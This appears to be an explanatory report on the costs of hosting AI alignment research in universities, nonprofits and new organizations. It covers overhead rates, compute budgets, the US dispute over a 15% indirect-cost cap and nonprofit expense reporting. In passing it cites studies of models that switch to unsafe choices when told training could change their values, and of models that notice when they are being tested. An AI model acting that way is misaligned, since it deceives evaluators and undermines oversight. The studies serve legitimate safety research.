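# Running alignment research in a university, an established nonprofit or a new organization: overhead, compute and startup time

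## The three kinds of host and what a research budget pays for

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. Some of this work happens inside the companies that build the largest models, and small grant-funded teams do much of the rest. A funder supporting one such team has to decide whether to place it in a university, an established nonprofit or a new organization founded for the purpose. The same researchers could do much the same project in any of them, but the choice affects how much of the grant goes to administration, how the team gets computing power, and how long the funder waits for a first result.

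Funders already sort their grants roughly by these three kinds of host. The 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered start-up packages for new academic labs, general support for existing research nonprofits, and seed money for new ones. Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants who wanted to start an organization faced more legal checks and a higher bar than other applicants.

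### Who employs, who signs, who buys

The host is the institution that employs the researchers and receives the grant.

In a university, a professor leads the project, but the university is the legal recipient of the money. It employs the postdoctoral researchers and engineers and enrols the doctoral students. A central research office normally signs the grant agreement, and a purchasing office handles contracts with suppliers. The professor chooses the research questions but usually cannot commit the university to a contract. Academics have tended to use computers that their institution already owns. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers, 85% of whom had no budget for renting machines from a cloud provider. The survey is more than two years old, and its small sample was recruited through social media and word of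 mouth, but the pattern is strong.

An established nonprofit already has legal status, staff, accounts and an operations team that handles finance, hiring, legal compliance and offices. It employs the researchers itself. Its director or head of operations signs contracts and often works in the same office as the people who will use the purchases. The operations team also holds the accounts with cloud providers and AI companies and pays the bills.

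A new organization, here a group in roughly its first two years, has to create all of this. The founders sign the contracts, open the computing accounts and run the payroll until they can hire someone to do it. In its guidance for institutional grantees, Coefficient Giving requires a legally formed entity with a bank account in its own name before it will pay, but doesn't require tax-exempt status. Founders who want to put off some of this work can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers the money for a fee. The sponsor signs the grant agreement and, in many arrangements, also legally employs the researchers.

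Two mixed cases come up often. One is a new team inside an existing nonprofit. Open Philanthropy put such teams in the same grant category as new institutes, which makes sense for judging the research, since the people and the agenda are untested. On cost and speed they are more like an established nonprofit, because they inherit an employer, a signatory and a set of accounts. Geodesic Research, for example, is a project of Meridian Cambridge. Its members wrote *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a study of how training data shapes a model's later behaviour, with researchers from two universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Much of the computing power came from a publicly backed supercomputing centre in Bristol, so the host on the grant agreement need not be the place that supplies the machines.

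The other mixed case is a company, sometimes a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. A company can take investment and sell services as well as receive grants. Coefficient Giving will fund organizations without tax-exempt status, but the checks on them are often stricter and take longer. Otherwise, a young company has the same work to do as any other new organization, and an older one has an operations team much like an established nonprofit's.

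### Direct and indirect costs

Most of a research budget goes to direct costs, which belong to one project. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, for example, covered the salaries of research staff, materials (including software and computing), travel and publication. Indirect costs, or overhead, are for things that many projects share, such as buildings, accounting and legal staff.

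US federal grant rules have no universal test for separating direct costs from indirect costs, or overhead. The rules, in eCFR's *Subpart E—Cost Principles*, define a direct cost as one that the recipient can identify with a particular award or activity easily and with a high degree of accuracy. They also require consistency, so that a recipient does not charge the same kind of expense both directly and through overhead. Administrative salaries normally count as indirect. A recipient may charge one directly only if the work is integral to the award, the person is identifiable with that award, and overhead does not already cover the salary.

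These rules apply to federal awards, not private gifts, but the same reasoning carries over and makes hosts harder to compare. An operations manager in a new four-person organization with a single grant spends all her time on one project, so a private funder may well accept her salary as a direct cost. In a university, central offices that serve hundreds of projects do the equivalent work, and the grant pays for it only as overhead. The new organization will then report lower overhead even if it spends more on administration per researcher.

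Computing costs are also hard to compare between hosts. The federal rules treat depreciation on equipment as an indirect cost but let a recipient charge directly for the services of a specialized facility. A cluster that a university lets its researchers use for free may therefore not appear in the project budget, while a nonprofit that rents the same processors will show the rent as a large direct cost.

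A further source of confusion is arithmetical. An indirect-cost rate is a percentage of direct costs, not of the whole grant. If the rate is *r*, the share of the grant that goes to overhead is

share = *r* ÷ (1 + *r*).

A 10% rate therefore takes 9.1% of the total (10 ÷ 110), and a 55% rate takes 35.5% (55 ÷ 155). A $1 million grant leaves about $909,000 for the project at the 10% rate and about $645,000 at the 55% rate. Reading "55% overhead" as "55 cents of every dollar" overstates the loss by more than half.

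A share of the total budget can also be mistaken for an indirect-cost rate, which is a percentage of direct costs. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, which limits universities to a 10% rate, includes an example to prevent this. A $110 grant can include $10 of indirect costs, but a $100 grant cannot, because its direct costs would then be $90 and the rate about 11%. Comparing hosts requires the same conversion when one quotes a rate and another quotes a share. A nonprofit that spends 20% of its total budget on administration has an indirect-cost rate of 25%.

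The 55% in this example is typical of the rates that large US research universities negotiate with the federal government. Such a rate applies only to part of the direct costs, so overhead can take up at most 35.5% of the grant. Most private funders of alignment work pay far less. Coefficient Giving typically limits overhead to 15% for organizations other than universities, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, limits it to 10% for projects funded by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. A lower rate does not necessarily mean that the university's true costs are lower.

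### Compute needs by type of research

Compute means processing power for training, running or studying AI models. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, with one GPU-hour being one hour's use of one graphics processor (GPU). The examples below use the RTX 3090, which fits in a desktop computer, and two data-centre GPUs, the A100 and the newer, faster H100. A team that only sends questions to a company's model, through an interface called an API, doesn't need its own GPUs and pays the company by the amount of text sent and received.

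Theoretical work needs the least compute. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is a mathematical analysis of a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. Its experiments on toy models, small artificial systems built to isolate one effect, took about half an hour each on a desktop graphics card. Training for a check on a real language model took a day on one A100 GPU.

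Behavioural tests put a model in a situation and record what it does. For *Tatemae* (2026), Leonesi, Corradini and colleagues at two universities gave six models a choice between a safe and an unsafe software tool. They looked for models that chose safely until a prompt told them that raters would score their answers and that low scores could change their values. Running each of the 108 scenarios five times per model, with eight calls per run, took 25,920 calls and cost about $160.

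In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) also ran behavioural tests through company interfaces, with no processors of their own, and spent about $200,000. The difference in spending comes from the design. One model played the auditor and simulated a working environment for another over as many as 30 turns. A plain audit of this kind cost between $0.83 and $1.53. The researchers wanted audits that a model could not easily tell from real use, so at each turn they had the auditor draft several versions of its next move and had a copy of the model under test criticize and rank them. That raised the cost to between $19 and $34 an audit. Judging how realistic the results were added a further cost of a similar order of magnitude.

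Most projects of this type probably fall well between those two. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures whether models notice that they are being tested, cost $2,627 in API charges to replicate. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models for about $1,000, although its researchers also had eight H100s for running the open models.

Interpretability research looks inside the model, so the team needs the weights, the numbers that training produces. The team works on open-weight models, whose developers have released the weights, and needs processors with enough memory to hold them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used one H100 processor at a time. Training its two main panels of autoencoders took about 84 hours, and evaluating them repeatedly at successive stages of training took 500 to 650 hours, or three to four weeks of continuous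 use.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can need just as little compute if the team trains only a small add-on called an adapter. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trained adapters to help models describe their own internal states in words. Training one adapter took 4 to 6 hours on a single A100 for the smaller models and 9 to 15 hours on three A100s for the largest. Evaluation again used more processor time than training. Fine-tuning all of a large model's weights would cost considerably more.

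Pre-training, which builds a model from scratch, takes far more compute. Tice and colleagues directly tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave by training otherwise similar models on different text. Each run produced a model of 6.9 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, and took about 20,000 H100-hours. One run would take more than three months on eight H100s, and the main comparison required at least three new runs.

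| Type of research | What the team needs | Compute in published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Often nothing beyond a desktop card | 30 minutes on an RTX 3090 per toy model; 24 hours on one A100 to train the language-model check (*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*) |
| Behavioural tests through a company's interface | An account and cash or credits | $160 (Leonesi and colleagues); $2,627 (*EvalDetectBench*); about $200,000 (Ahlqvist and colleagues) |
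| Interpretability on open-weight models | One data-centre processor for weeks | 500–650 H100-hours for the main evaluations (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) |
| Fine-tuning with small adapters | One to three data-centre processors for hours at a time | 180–220 A100-hours for the whole project, plus about $300 of API use (*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*) |
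| Pre-training | A large cluster or a supercomputer allocation | About 20,000 H100-hours per run (Tice and colleagues) |

Each of these figures comes from a single project, and published totals tend to run low because they can leave out false starts. Ahlqvist and colleagues report spending a further $32,000 on false starts. They also found that a flaw in how their code reused text it had already sent had more than doubled the cost of an audit on one of the models. A sensible budget has room for both false starts and coding errors.

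How much the choice of host matters for compute therefore depends on the type of research. For theory it hardly matters. For behavioural tests, the host must be able to pay an AI company's bills promptly, and the largest bills can match one or two salaries. Interpretability and light fine-tuning need steady access to a few good processors, which any of the hosts might own or rent at market price. For pre-training, the team needs a host that can win a large allocation or a donor of machines, and even a large cash grant may not be enough.

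### Time to first result

Time to first result is the number of months from a stated starting point to the team's first public technical result: a paper, a technical report, or a dataset or tool that others can use. A website or a research agenda does not count.

Time to first result can be measured from the application, the funding decision or the founding of the organization, and the choice changes the answer a good deal. Suppose that founders incorporate in July, apply for a grant in January, learn in April that they have it, and publish in October. Their first result took fifteen months from founding, nine from application and six from the decision. All three figures are correct, so supporters and critics of new organizations can each choose the one that suits their case. A university lab may be decades old, so comparisons across hosts have to start from the application or the decision.

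A funder usually decides to award a grant before the paperwork is complete. Under Coefficient Giving's terms, a grant takes effect by default when the last party signs, and spending before that date does not count towards it. A host can therefore start work between the decision and the signing only if it has reserves.

Time to first result is useful for estimating how much delay the host causes when the project is the same, but it doesn't measure the value of the research. A $160 behavioural test can be ready long before a set of pre-training runs has finished, regardless of which contributes more to the field. Teams can also rush out a minor result just to have one.

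## University indirect-cost rates and who pays them

A US research university negotiates an indirect-cost rate with the federal government every few years, and federal agencies use that rate to pay the university's overhead. Private funders can set their own terms. Those that fund alignment research mostly allow a university a small fraction of its negotiated rate, so the university has to cover the difference from other sources or decline the grant.

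### How a US university's rate is set

To calculate its indirect-cost rate, a university starts with its accounts for a recent year. It removes costs that the government won't pay, such as lobbying and fundraising, and sorts the remaining shared costs into two pools. The facilities pool includes depreciation on buildings and equipment, interest on construction loans, utilities, maintenance and libraries. The administrative pool includes central accounting, the grants office, legal compliance and departmental administration.

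Most of these costs support teaching as well as research, so the university next works out how much of each pool belongs to research. It might split the cost of a building according to floor space, and the cost of the accounting office according to how much each activity spends. It then divides research's share of each pool by the modified total direct costs of its research projects. These exclude items that would attract overhead out of proportion to the work they cause, mainly equipment, building work, rent, tuition for research students, fellowships, and the part of each subgrant to another institution above $50,000.

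The two divisions give two percentages. The negotiated rate is their sum, except that federal rules cap the administrative part at 26%:

rate = *F* ÷ *M* + the smaller of *A* ÷ *M* and 26%

Here *F* and *A* are research's shares of the facilities and administrative cost pools, and *M* is modified total direct costs. Suppose *M* is $400 million, *F* is $116 million and *A* is $120 million. The facilities part of the rate is 29%. The administrative part would be 30%, but the cap cuts it to 26%, so the rate is 55%. Even if every sponsor paid the full rate, the university would have to cover the remaining $16 million of administrative costs itself.

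Federal officials review the calculation and may negotiate a lower rate. The agreed rate usually holds for two to four years. The 26% cap applies only to universities, so a nonprofit that negotiates a rate can recover all of its administrative costs.

Comparing on-campus and off-campus rates suggests roughly how much of the total comes from buildings. Washington State University negotiated 53% for research on campus and 26% off campus, according to a lawsuit described in The Spokesman-Review's *Federal appeals court blocks plan that would cut $120 million*. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) and its engineering school, where the computer scientists work, ask companies and foreign governments for at least 68.5% on campus and 26% off campus, according to Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*. An off-campus project hardly uses the university's buildings, so its rate is more or less the administrative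 part alone, and at both universities it equals the cap on administrative costs. If the on-campus rates include the same 26 points, facilities account for 27 points at Washington State and 42.5 at Harvard, and for the whole difference between the two universities' rates.

A university normally has one rate for on-campus research, so it charges an alignment theorist with a desk and a laptop the same percentage as a biologist with a ventilated laboratory.

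The Scientist's *Indirect Cost Caps* puts the rates of the top research universities at 60% to 70%. In fiscal year 2023, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid $9 billion in indirect costs on $26 billion in direct costs, an average of about 35%. The average is much lower than the top rates because some institutions have low rates and the exclusions reduce the amount to which any rate applies.

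A budget of $1 million in direct costs for an invented alignment project shows how much the exclusions matter:

| Item | Direct cost | Part that counts towards modified total direct costs |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits of postdocs and an engineer | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Pay of doctoral students | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Tuition for doctoral students | $60,000 | $0 |
| A server bought for the project | $90,000 | $0 |
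| Cloud computing and access to company models | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Travel and publication | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Subgrant to another university | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,000,000** | **$750,000** |

At a 55% rate, the overhead is $412,500, which is 41% of direct costs and 29% of the $1,412,500 total. Applying the rate to all $1 million of direct costs would give $550,000. If the funder had capped the total grant at $1 million, a project with the same mix of spending would have about $708,000 for direct costs.

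### Full economic costing in the UK

British universities start from the full cost of a project. Under full economic costing, a university adds up the staff and materials that the project needs, the lead researcher's time, the use of buildings, and a contribution to central services. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, normally pays 80% of the total. The university has to find the other 20%, so some under-recovery is part of the system from the start. (Under-recovery is the gap between the indirect costs that a project causes and those that its funder pays.)

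Under the British method, universities also charge for buildings and central services by the number of researchers, not as a percentage of spending. Adding £100,000 of cloud computing to a project therefore adds no overhead, but adding a researcher does. In the American budget above, the $100,000 for cloud computing and model access added $55,000 of overhead.

Charities that fund research in the UK commonly pay only the direct costs. In England, the government gives universities separate funding to cover part of the shortfall on charity grants, an arrangement with no close equivalent in the US.

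### The dispute over a flat 15% rate

On 7 February 2025 NIH announced that from 10 February it would cap indirect-cost rates at 15% on both new and existing grants. It expected to save $4 billion, which it planned to spend on the direct costs of research, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*. *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives the example of a university with a 60% rate, whose overhead on $1 million of direct costs would have fallen from about $600,000 to $150,000.

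States, universities and medical associations sued immediately, and a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the policy, making the block permanent in April 2025. The Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) also announced 15% caps, which courts blocked too. Negotiated rates therefore did not change in 2025, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case*, an account by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations.

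The Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the ruling against NIH's new policy on 5 January 2026. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that represented some of the plaintiffs, summarizes the court's reasoning. After the first Trump administration proposed a cap in 2017, Congress attached a condition to NIH's funding that kept the system of negotiated rates in place. The judges held that the new policy violated this condition. They also held that it violated the agency's own regulations in two ways. The regulations allow NIH to depart from a negotiated rate for a single award or a class of awards, but not for every grant at once. They also require NIH to announce a change before carrying it out as a separate step, and NIH had done both together.

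The ruling addressed who may change the rates and how, not whether 15% is too little. Congress could still cap the rates by law.

The administration let the deadline for an appeal to the Supreme Court pass in April 2026 and dropped its appeals in the other three cases. It also included the 15% cap in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Susan Collins and Shelley Moore Capito, two Republican senators who oversee the relevant spending bills, rejected a uniform cap within weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators spurn budget request for NIH overhead cost cap* (2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee also rejected it in its health bill, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) from COSSA, a consortium of social science associations.

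NSF is the more relevant agency for alignment researchers because it funds much of US academic computer science. *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), compiled by APLU, an association of public universities, reproduces a House committee bill that would require NSF to keep applying negotiated rates as it did in fiscal 2024. The Senate's November drafts also lock in the fiscal 2024 rates, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group.

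None of these bills had become law by late November 2026, and a stopgap law funded the government until 11 December. *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule, Even if Not in Bills* (Quinn, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for the Senate committee's Republicans expected no full-year bill to move before then. So going into December, the negotiated rates were still in force, the 15% cap was still only a request, and both chambers' drafts were against it.

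In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a proposal, separate from the cap, that would give political appointees more control over federal grants and let agencies cancel them more easily. It would leave the negotiated-rate system unchanged, which Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* attributes to Congress's demand for further study before any change. Congress has barred OMB from advancing the rule until 11 December. NSF had proposed matching changes to its own rules but withdrew them in October, according to Knott (2026), in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*. For a university lab, the OMB proposal would affect how secure a federal grant is once awarded but would hardly affect its overhead.

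During the dispute, the Joint Associations Group, a coalition of higher education and research associations, drew up the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model as the universities' alternative to a cap. FAIR would keep today's direct costs as one category and split indirect costs into two. One would cover support that a university can trace to particular projects, such as laboratory space or regulatory compliance, and the other would cover general operations such as payroll. Funders could then see what they were paying for, but universities would have to do a good deal of new accounting.

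Congress has not adopted FAIR. The fiscal 2026 funding laws kept the existing system, though the accompanying statements said FAIR deserved further consideration. The American Institute of Physics described the instruction to agencies as one to study alternatives but not implement them. The 2026 defence authorization act bars the Secretary of Defense from changing indirect-cost rates until he certifies that the department has worked with the research community to develop a model that lowers the rate for every university and nonprofit concerned. The House health bill's report rejected the 15% cap but, as COSSA observed, offered no path forward. The coalition wants Congress to enact FAIR across the government with a two-year transition.

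### What private funders of alignment research pay

Private funders don't have to follow federal indirect-cost rates. The most important rule for alignment groups is Coefficient Giving's 10% limit for universities, which the funder describes as non-negotiable. Its limit for other organizations is typically 15%, and applicants can raise concerns about it. Universities probably get the lower limit because they can use tuition and endowments to pay for administration. A small research nonprofit has neither, so it needs funders to pay for staff such as a bookkeeper. A nonprofit can also receive general support, which it may spend on research or administration, and a cap on indirect costs then has little effect.

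The amount a university can charge for overhead also depends on which costs the rate covers. Coefficient Giving's 10% rate covers equipment and tuition, but the main grantee can't charge overhead on money it passes to subgrantees. GiveWell, which funds global health rather than alignment, also limits universities to 10%, but it lets them include the first $25,000 given to each subgrantee. In GiveWell's example, a university has $100,000 of direct costs and passes $40,000 of that to a subgrantee. The university excludes $15,000 of the subgrant and charges 10% on the remaining $85,000, or $8,500. Coefficient Giving's rule would allow $6,000 on the same budget.

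The Alignment Project is a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Cost Guidance* lets applicants claim no overhead, claim overhead at 20% of labour costs, or calculate their actual overhead and submit the figures for review. The 20% option needs no further documents, and successful applications that use it go through much faster. Unlike UK Research and Innovation, the fund pays all of a project's eligible costs. Applicants can also count some office staff, such as project managers, as direct costs if those staff work directly on the project.

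Calculating indirect costs as a percentage of labour gives a higher overall rate to projects that spend mostly on people. If salaries make up half of direct costs, 20% of labour equals a 10% indirect-cost rate. A project that spends nine-tenths of its money on computing would get only 2%, though it may also need less administration per pound.

The table below applies these rules to the $1 million budget from earlier. It includes Harvard FAS's 15% minimum rate for grants from foundations and nonprofits, which is charged on all costs except capital equipment. It doesn't adjust for differences in currency or limits on what each funder will cover.

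| Rule | Amount it applies to | Overhead | Share of total grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rate of 55% | $750,000 | $412,500 | 29.2% |
| Harvard FAS's 68.5% for companies and foreign governments | $750,000 | $513,750 | 33.9% |
| Harvard FAS's 15% minimum for foundations | $910,000 | $136,500 | 12.0% |
| The Alignment Project's 20% of labour costs | $580,000 | $116,000 | 10.4% |
| GiveWell's 10% for universities | $875,000 | $87,500 | 8.0% |
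| Coefficient Giving's 10% for universities | $850,000 | $85,000 | 7.8% |

Coefficient Giving would pay about a fifth of the overhead that a federal agency would pay on the same work. At a university with a 55% rate, that would leave $327,500 of overhead unrecovered.

### The argument over low caps

Funders who set low caps argue that universities have other income. In the extreme case, Harvard, the endowment was $68 billion in June 2026, and withdrawals from it supplied 39% of operating revenue that year, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Harvard logs $100M surplus despite 20% drop in federal research money*. A foundation with a few million dollars for a neglected problem can reasonably question spending any of it on Harvard's overhead, such as heating.

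Universities, including Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, say that when an outside funder doesn't pay for overhead, they have to divert funds from other priorities. In fiscal 2026, Harvard as a whole spent $400 million of its own money on research, about a third of the $1.2 billion total. Both sides can cite these figures, which show that Harvard can afford to subsidize research and that it already does so on a large scale. They are weak evidence about what a state university with a small endowment could afford. Donors have also restricted what Harvard may do with much of its money.

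A stronger argument for low caps is that a team of three people who need desks adds much less than 55% in overhead, because the university already has the building and the accounting staff. The negotiated rate is an average over all kinds of research, including work that needs expensive laboratories, which most alignment research doesn't need, apart from its computing. The $327,500 in the example is under-recovery by the university's accounting, but the extra cost the university actually bears is probably much smaller.

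But this reasoning works only while someone else pays the shared costs, such as buildings. Every sponsor can say that its own project adds little to them, and if all sponsors paid on that basis, nobody would cover them. So far the federal government has paid the largest part, which is how foundation rates became part of the dispute over the 15% cap. In its notice, NIH pointed out that universities accept much lower rates from foundations and asked why the taxpayer should pay more. Universities replied that they can accept those rates only because federal grants pay closer to the full cost.

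The federal dispute therefore affects alignment funders indirectly. If Congress imposed a 15% cap, universities would have less money to subsidize private grants, and more of them might insist on a minimum rate. Setting a low cap on indirect costs is a good bargain for a funder as long as the university accepts it and provides the same services, which depends on the university's own rules.

### What a university can do about a low rate

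Many universities will accept a foundation's lower rate if the foundation has a published policy that applies to every applicant. This may be why Coefficient Giving makes no exceptions to its 10% limit for universities. If a research office knows that no other university gets more than 10%, it has little reason to ask for more, and the professor avoids a negotiation between funder and employer.

Harvard FAS and the engineering school have a stricter pilot policy, which began in November 2025. They accept a foundation grant that pays less than 15% in indirect costs only if the researcher makes up the difference. In the example budget, the 15% minimum is $136,500 and Coefficient Giving's limit is $85,000, so the researcher has to find $51,500.

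The researcher can do this by moving costs into the direct budget. The policy allows a grant to pay part of a professor's academic-year salary that Harvard would otherwise cover, or costs such as rent, office supplies and administrative salaries that the faculty normally pays centrally. The funder's rules must allow the charge, and the cost must support the project. If the funder agrees to a larger grant, it pays the additional $51,500 as direct costs. If the total is fixed, the money comes out of the research. Using the grant to pay salary that Harvard would have paid anyway buys no additional alignment work.

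A researcher with unrestricted funds can use those instead, which protects the project's budget but uses money that could have paid for something else. In rare cases where neither method works, the researcher can ask for a waiver, and the faculty absorbs the loss. In the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the Dean's Office must approve any waiver above $50,000, and the hypothetical project would need slightly more than that. Harvard will not accept the grant without one of these arrangements.

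Harvard exempts some grants from its 15% minimum. It accepts the funder's own rate for postdoctoral fellowships and for direct support of students, including dissertation grants led by the student. A professor's grant that also pays students does not qualify. Early-career awards qualify if the funder's call is specifically for early-career researchers and the lead researcher is untenured and within ten years of a PhD. The minimum also does not apply to capital equipment. A funder that wants to support one doctoral student's alignment research at Harvard could therefore pay less overhead through a fellowship than through a grant to the student's supervisor.

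Calling the money a gift helps much less. Harvard FAS also takes at least 15% of spending from current-use gifts, except for direct student support, and generally refuses gifts whose terms forbid the charge.

These rules come from one wealthy university, and others may well be more relaxed. Still, they show that more than 10% of direct costs can go towards a university's shared costs even when a funder sets a 10% cap. A funder comparing hosts should ask the university whether it has its own minimum rate, and check whether the proposed direct budget includes salaries or rent that the university would normally pay.

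### Buying outside the university

A funder can also keep some of the money out of the university's accounts by giving it to an outside charity that supports the research group. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity, was founded in 2017 to help university groups that work on risks to humanity's survival. It worked early on with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and later with groups at other universities.

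The funder gives the money to BERI, and the research group tells BERI what it needs. BERI then buys the equipment, pays for computing or travel, or hires a contractor or research assistant for the group. Because BERI is the purchaser or employer, the university's purchasing and hiring procedures mostly don't apply, though the university still decides who may use its offices and networks. The university charges no overhead on this money because it never receives it.

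This still leaves administrative costs, because BERI has to fund its own payroll and accounting. It also can't fully replace a grant to the university, since professors and doctoral students are normally paid through the university and students owe it tuition. The group also still uses university offices, and BERI's purchases contribute nothing toward them.

The savings from this arrangement depend on the overhead rate the university would otherwise charge. In the example budget, BERI could take over the $100,000 for computing and model access and the $20,000 for travel and publication. Before subtracting BERI's own costs, this would avoid $66,000 of university overhead at a 55% rate, but only $12,000 under Coefficient Giving's 10% limit. For most private alignment grants, the stronger reason to use BERI is that it can buy and hire quickly.

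## Administrative costs in established nonprofits

Unlike a university lab, an established nonprofit has to fund its own accountants, managers and office from grants and donations. In the US it has to publish these administrative costs, so outsiders can look them up for many alignment nonprofits. But the reported figures depend so much on how each organization classifies its spending that one with higher administrative costs than another can report lower ones.

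### How a nonprofit sorts its spending

A US charity must file Form 990, an annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), once its revenue reaches $200,000 or its assets reach $500,000. In one part of the form, the charity divides each type of spending, such as salaries, rent and travel, among three columns. Program expenses cover the work the charity exists to do. Management and general expenses cover running the organization, including accounting and human resources. The third column is for fundraising.

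A charity has a lot of discretion over how it classifies its costs. It can generally use its own system for allocating them, according to the accounting firm Wegner CPAs' *Cost Allocation on the IRS Form 990*, though it must count grants to others as program expenses. The IRS rarely checks these allocations, and was auditing only about 1.3% of nonprofits a year when Nonprofit Quarterly looked into it. Independent auditors examine the accounts of many larger charities, but they start from management's allocations.

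Two alignment nonprofits classify rent in opposite ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, counted all but $436 of its $483,304 rent as management spending, according to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. FAR.AI, a technical research group founded in 2022, counted all but $244 of its $517,275 rent in 2024 as program spending, according to Siviq, a website that reproduces tax returns. FAR.AI has reason to do this because it runs a shared office for 40 to 50 outside researchers as one of its programs. MIRI also shares its office, and collected $243,975 in fees for it in 2025, but still counts nearly all its rent as management spending.

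Nonprofits can also report compute as either a program or a management expense. FAR.AI put $1.92 million of information technology spending, probably mostly on compute, under programs and $1,719 under management. Ought, a nonprofit that built research tools from language models, put $759,389 of its $904,741 in technology spending for 2023 under management, according to Siviq.

A nonprofit allocates salaries by estimating how staff divide their time. FAR.AI assigned 22.5% of its officers' pay to management, and the same percentage of other wages, payroll taxes and benefits. It evidently applied one ratio to everyone, from the chief operating officer to the research engineers. That ratio may be a fair estimate for the whole staff, but a funder can't use it to work out how many people work in operations.

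Program spending also covers more than research. Of FAR.AI's $7.52 million in program spending, $2.96 million went to its own research programs, $1.46 million to outside researchers and $1.14 million to the shared office. In 2022 Redwood Research, another alignment nonprofit, listed its shared office, Constellation, as a program alongside its research. It spent $2.07 million of its $12.8 million that year on rent and other occupancy costs, according to Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

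### What alignment nonprofits report

The table below shows rates calculated from published figures by dividing management and fundraising spending by program spending. MIRI's 2024 figures come from its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, and 84% of that went to programs, according to GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*. The figures for the AI Objectives Institute, a much smaller group, come from Impala's *Ai Objectives Institute*.

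| Organization and year | Total spending | Management, share of total | Fundraising, share of total | Rate on program spending | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | $7.66 million | 26.2% | 1.1% | 37.6% | Not given | MIRI |
| MIRI, 2024 | $6.51 million | 22.7% | 0.3% | 30.0% | 28 | MIRI |
| FAR.AI, 2024 | $8.60 million | 12.6% | 0% | 14.4% | 22 | Siviq |
| METR, 2024 | $8.23 million | 16% with fundraising | Included in management | About 19% | At least 11 | GiveRadar, ProPublica |
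| AI Objectives Institute, 2024 | $1.11 million | 12.9% | 5.2% | 22.1% | Not given | Impala |

Single-year returns on Siviq give similar rates for two other small groups, 14% for Palisade Research and 16% for the EleutherAI Institute. ProPublica's summary *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows that Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, down from $12.6 million the year before, but doesn't separate management from programs.

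The employee numbers are rough because Form 990 counts everyone on the payroll at any time in the year, including people who left, and omits contractors. MIRI is also no longer a typical research group, since more than two-thirds of its program spending in 2025 went to outreach.

A single year's rate can also be misleading. The figures in MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) put its rate at 42% in 2022 and 17% in 2023, when its program spending rose by 60% and its management costs fell. The rate later rose to 30% and then 38%. The AI Objectives Institute's rate fell from 59% in 2023 to 22% in 2024. A funder should ask for several years of accounts, especially from a small organization.

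### Comparing the figures with a university's rate

If a nonprofit reports 13% of its spending as management, that figure isn't directly comparable to a university's 55% indirect-cost rate, because the nonprofit's figure is a share of total spending and the university's is a percentage of modified total direct costs. The university's rate also includes the cost of its buildings, whereas the nonprofit may have counted its rent as program spending.

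The next table shows FAR.AI's 2024 accounts and MIRI's 2025 accounts adjusted for these differences. It excludes all grants to others, although the federal method would include the first $50,000 of each, and it does not adjust for equipment.

| How the costs are counted | FAR.AI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Management and fundraising as a share of total spending | 12.6% | 27.3% |
| As a rate on program spending | 14.4% | 37.6% |
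| Leaving out grants to others | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Leaving out grants, with all rent in programs | 17.9% | 26.6% |
| Leaving out grants, with all rent in indirect costs | 28.9% | 37.6% |

The last row is the closest to a university's rate, but it only approximates one. It counts the rent for FAR.AI's outside researchers as overhead, and it includes fundraising, which a university can't include in its negotiated rate. FAR.AI's figure in the last row is more than double its figure in the first, although its spending is the same in both.

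Most of the remaining gap between the two nonprofits comes from other costs in the denominator, such as FAR.AI's large technology bill. The order reverses on salaries alone, since FAR.AI spent 29 cents on management salaries for every dollar of program salaries and MIRI spent 22 cents. FAR.AI's lower published ratio is therefore poor evidence that it runs a leaner operations team.

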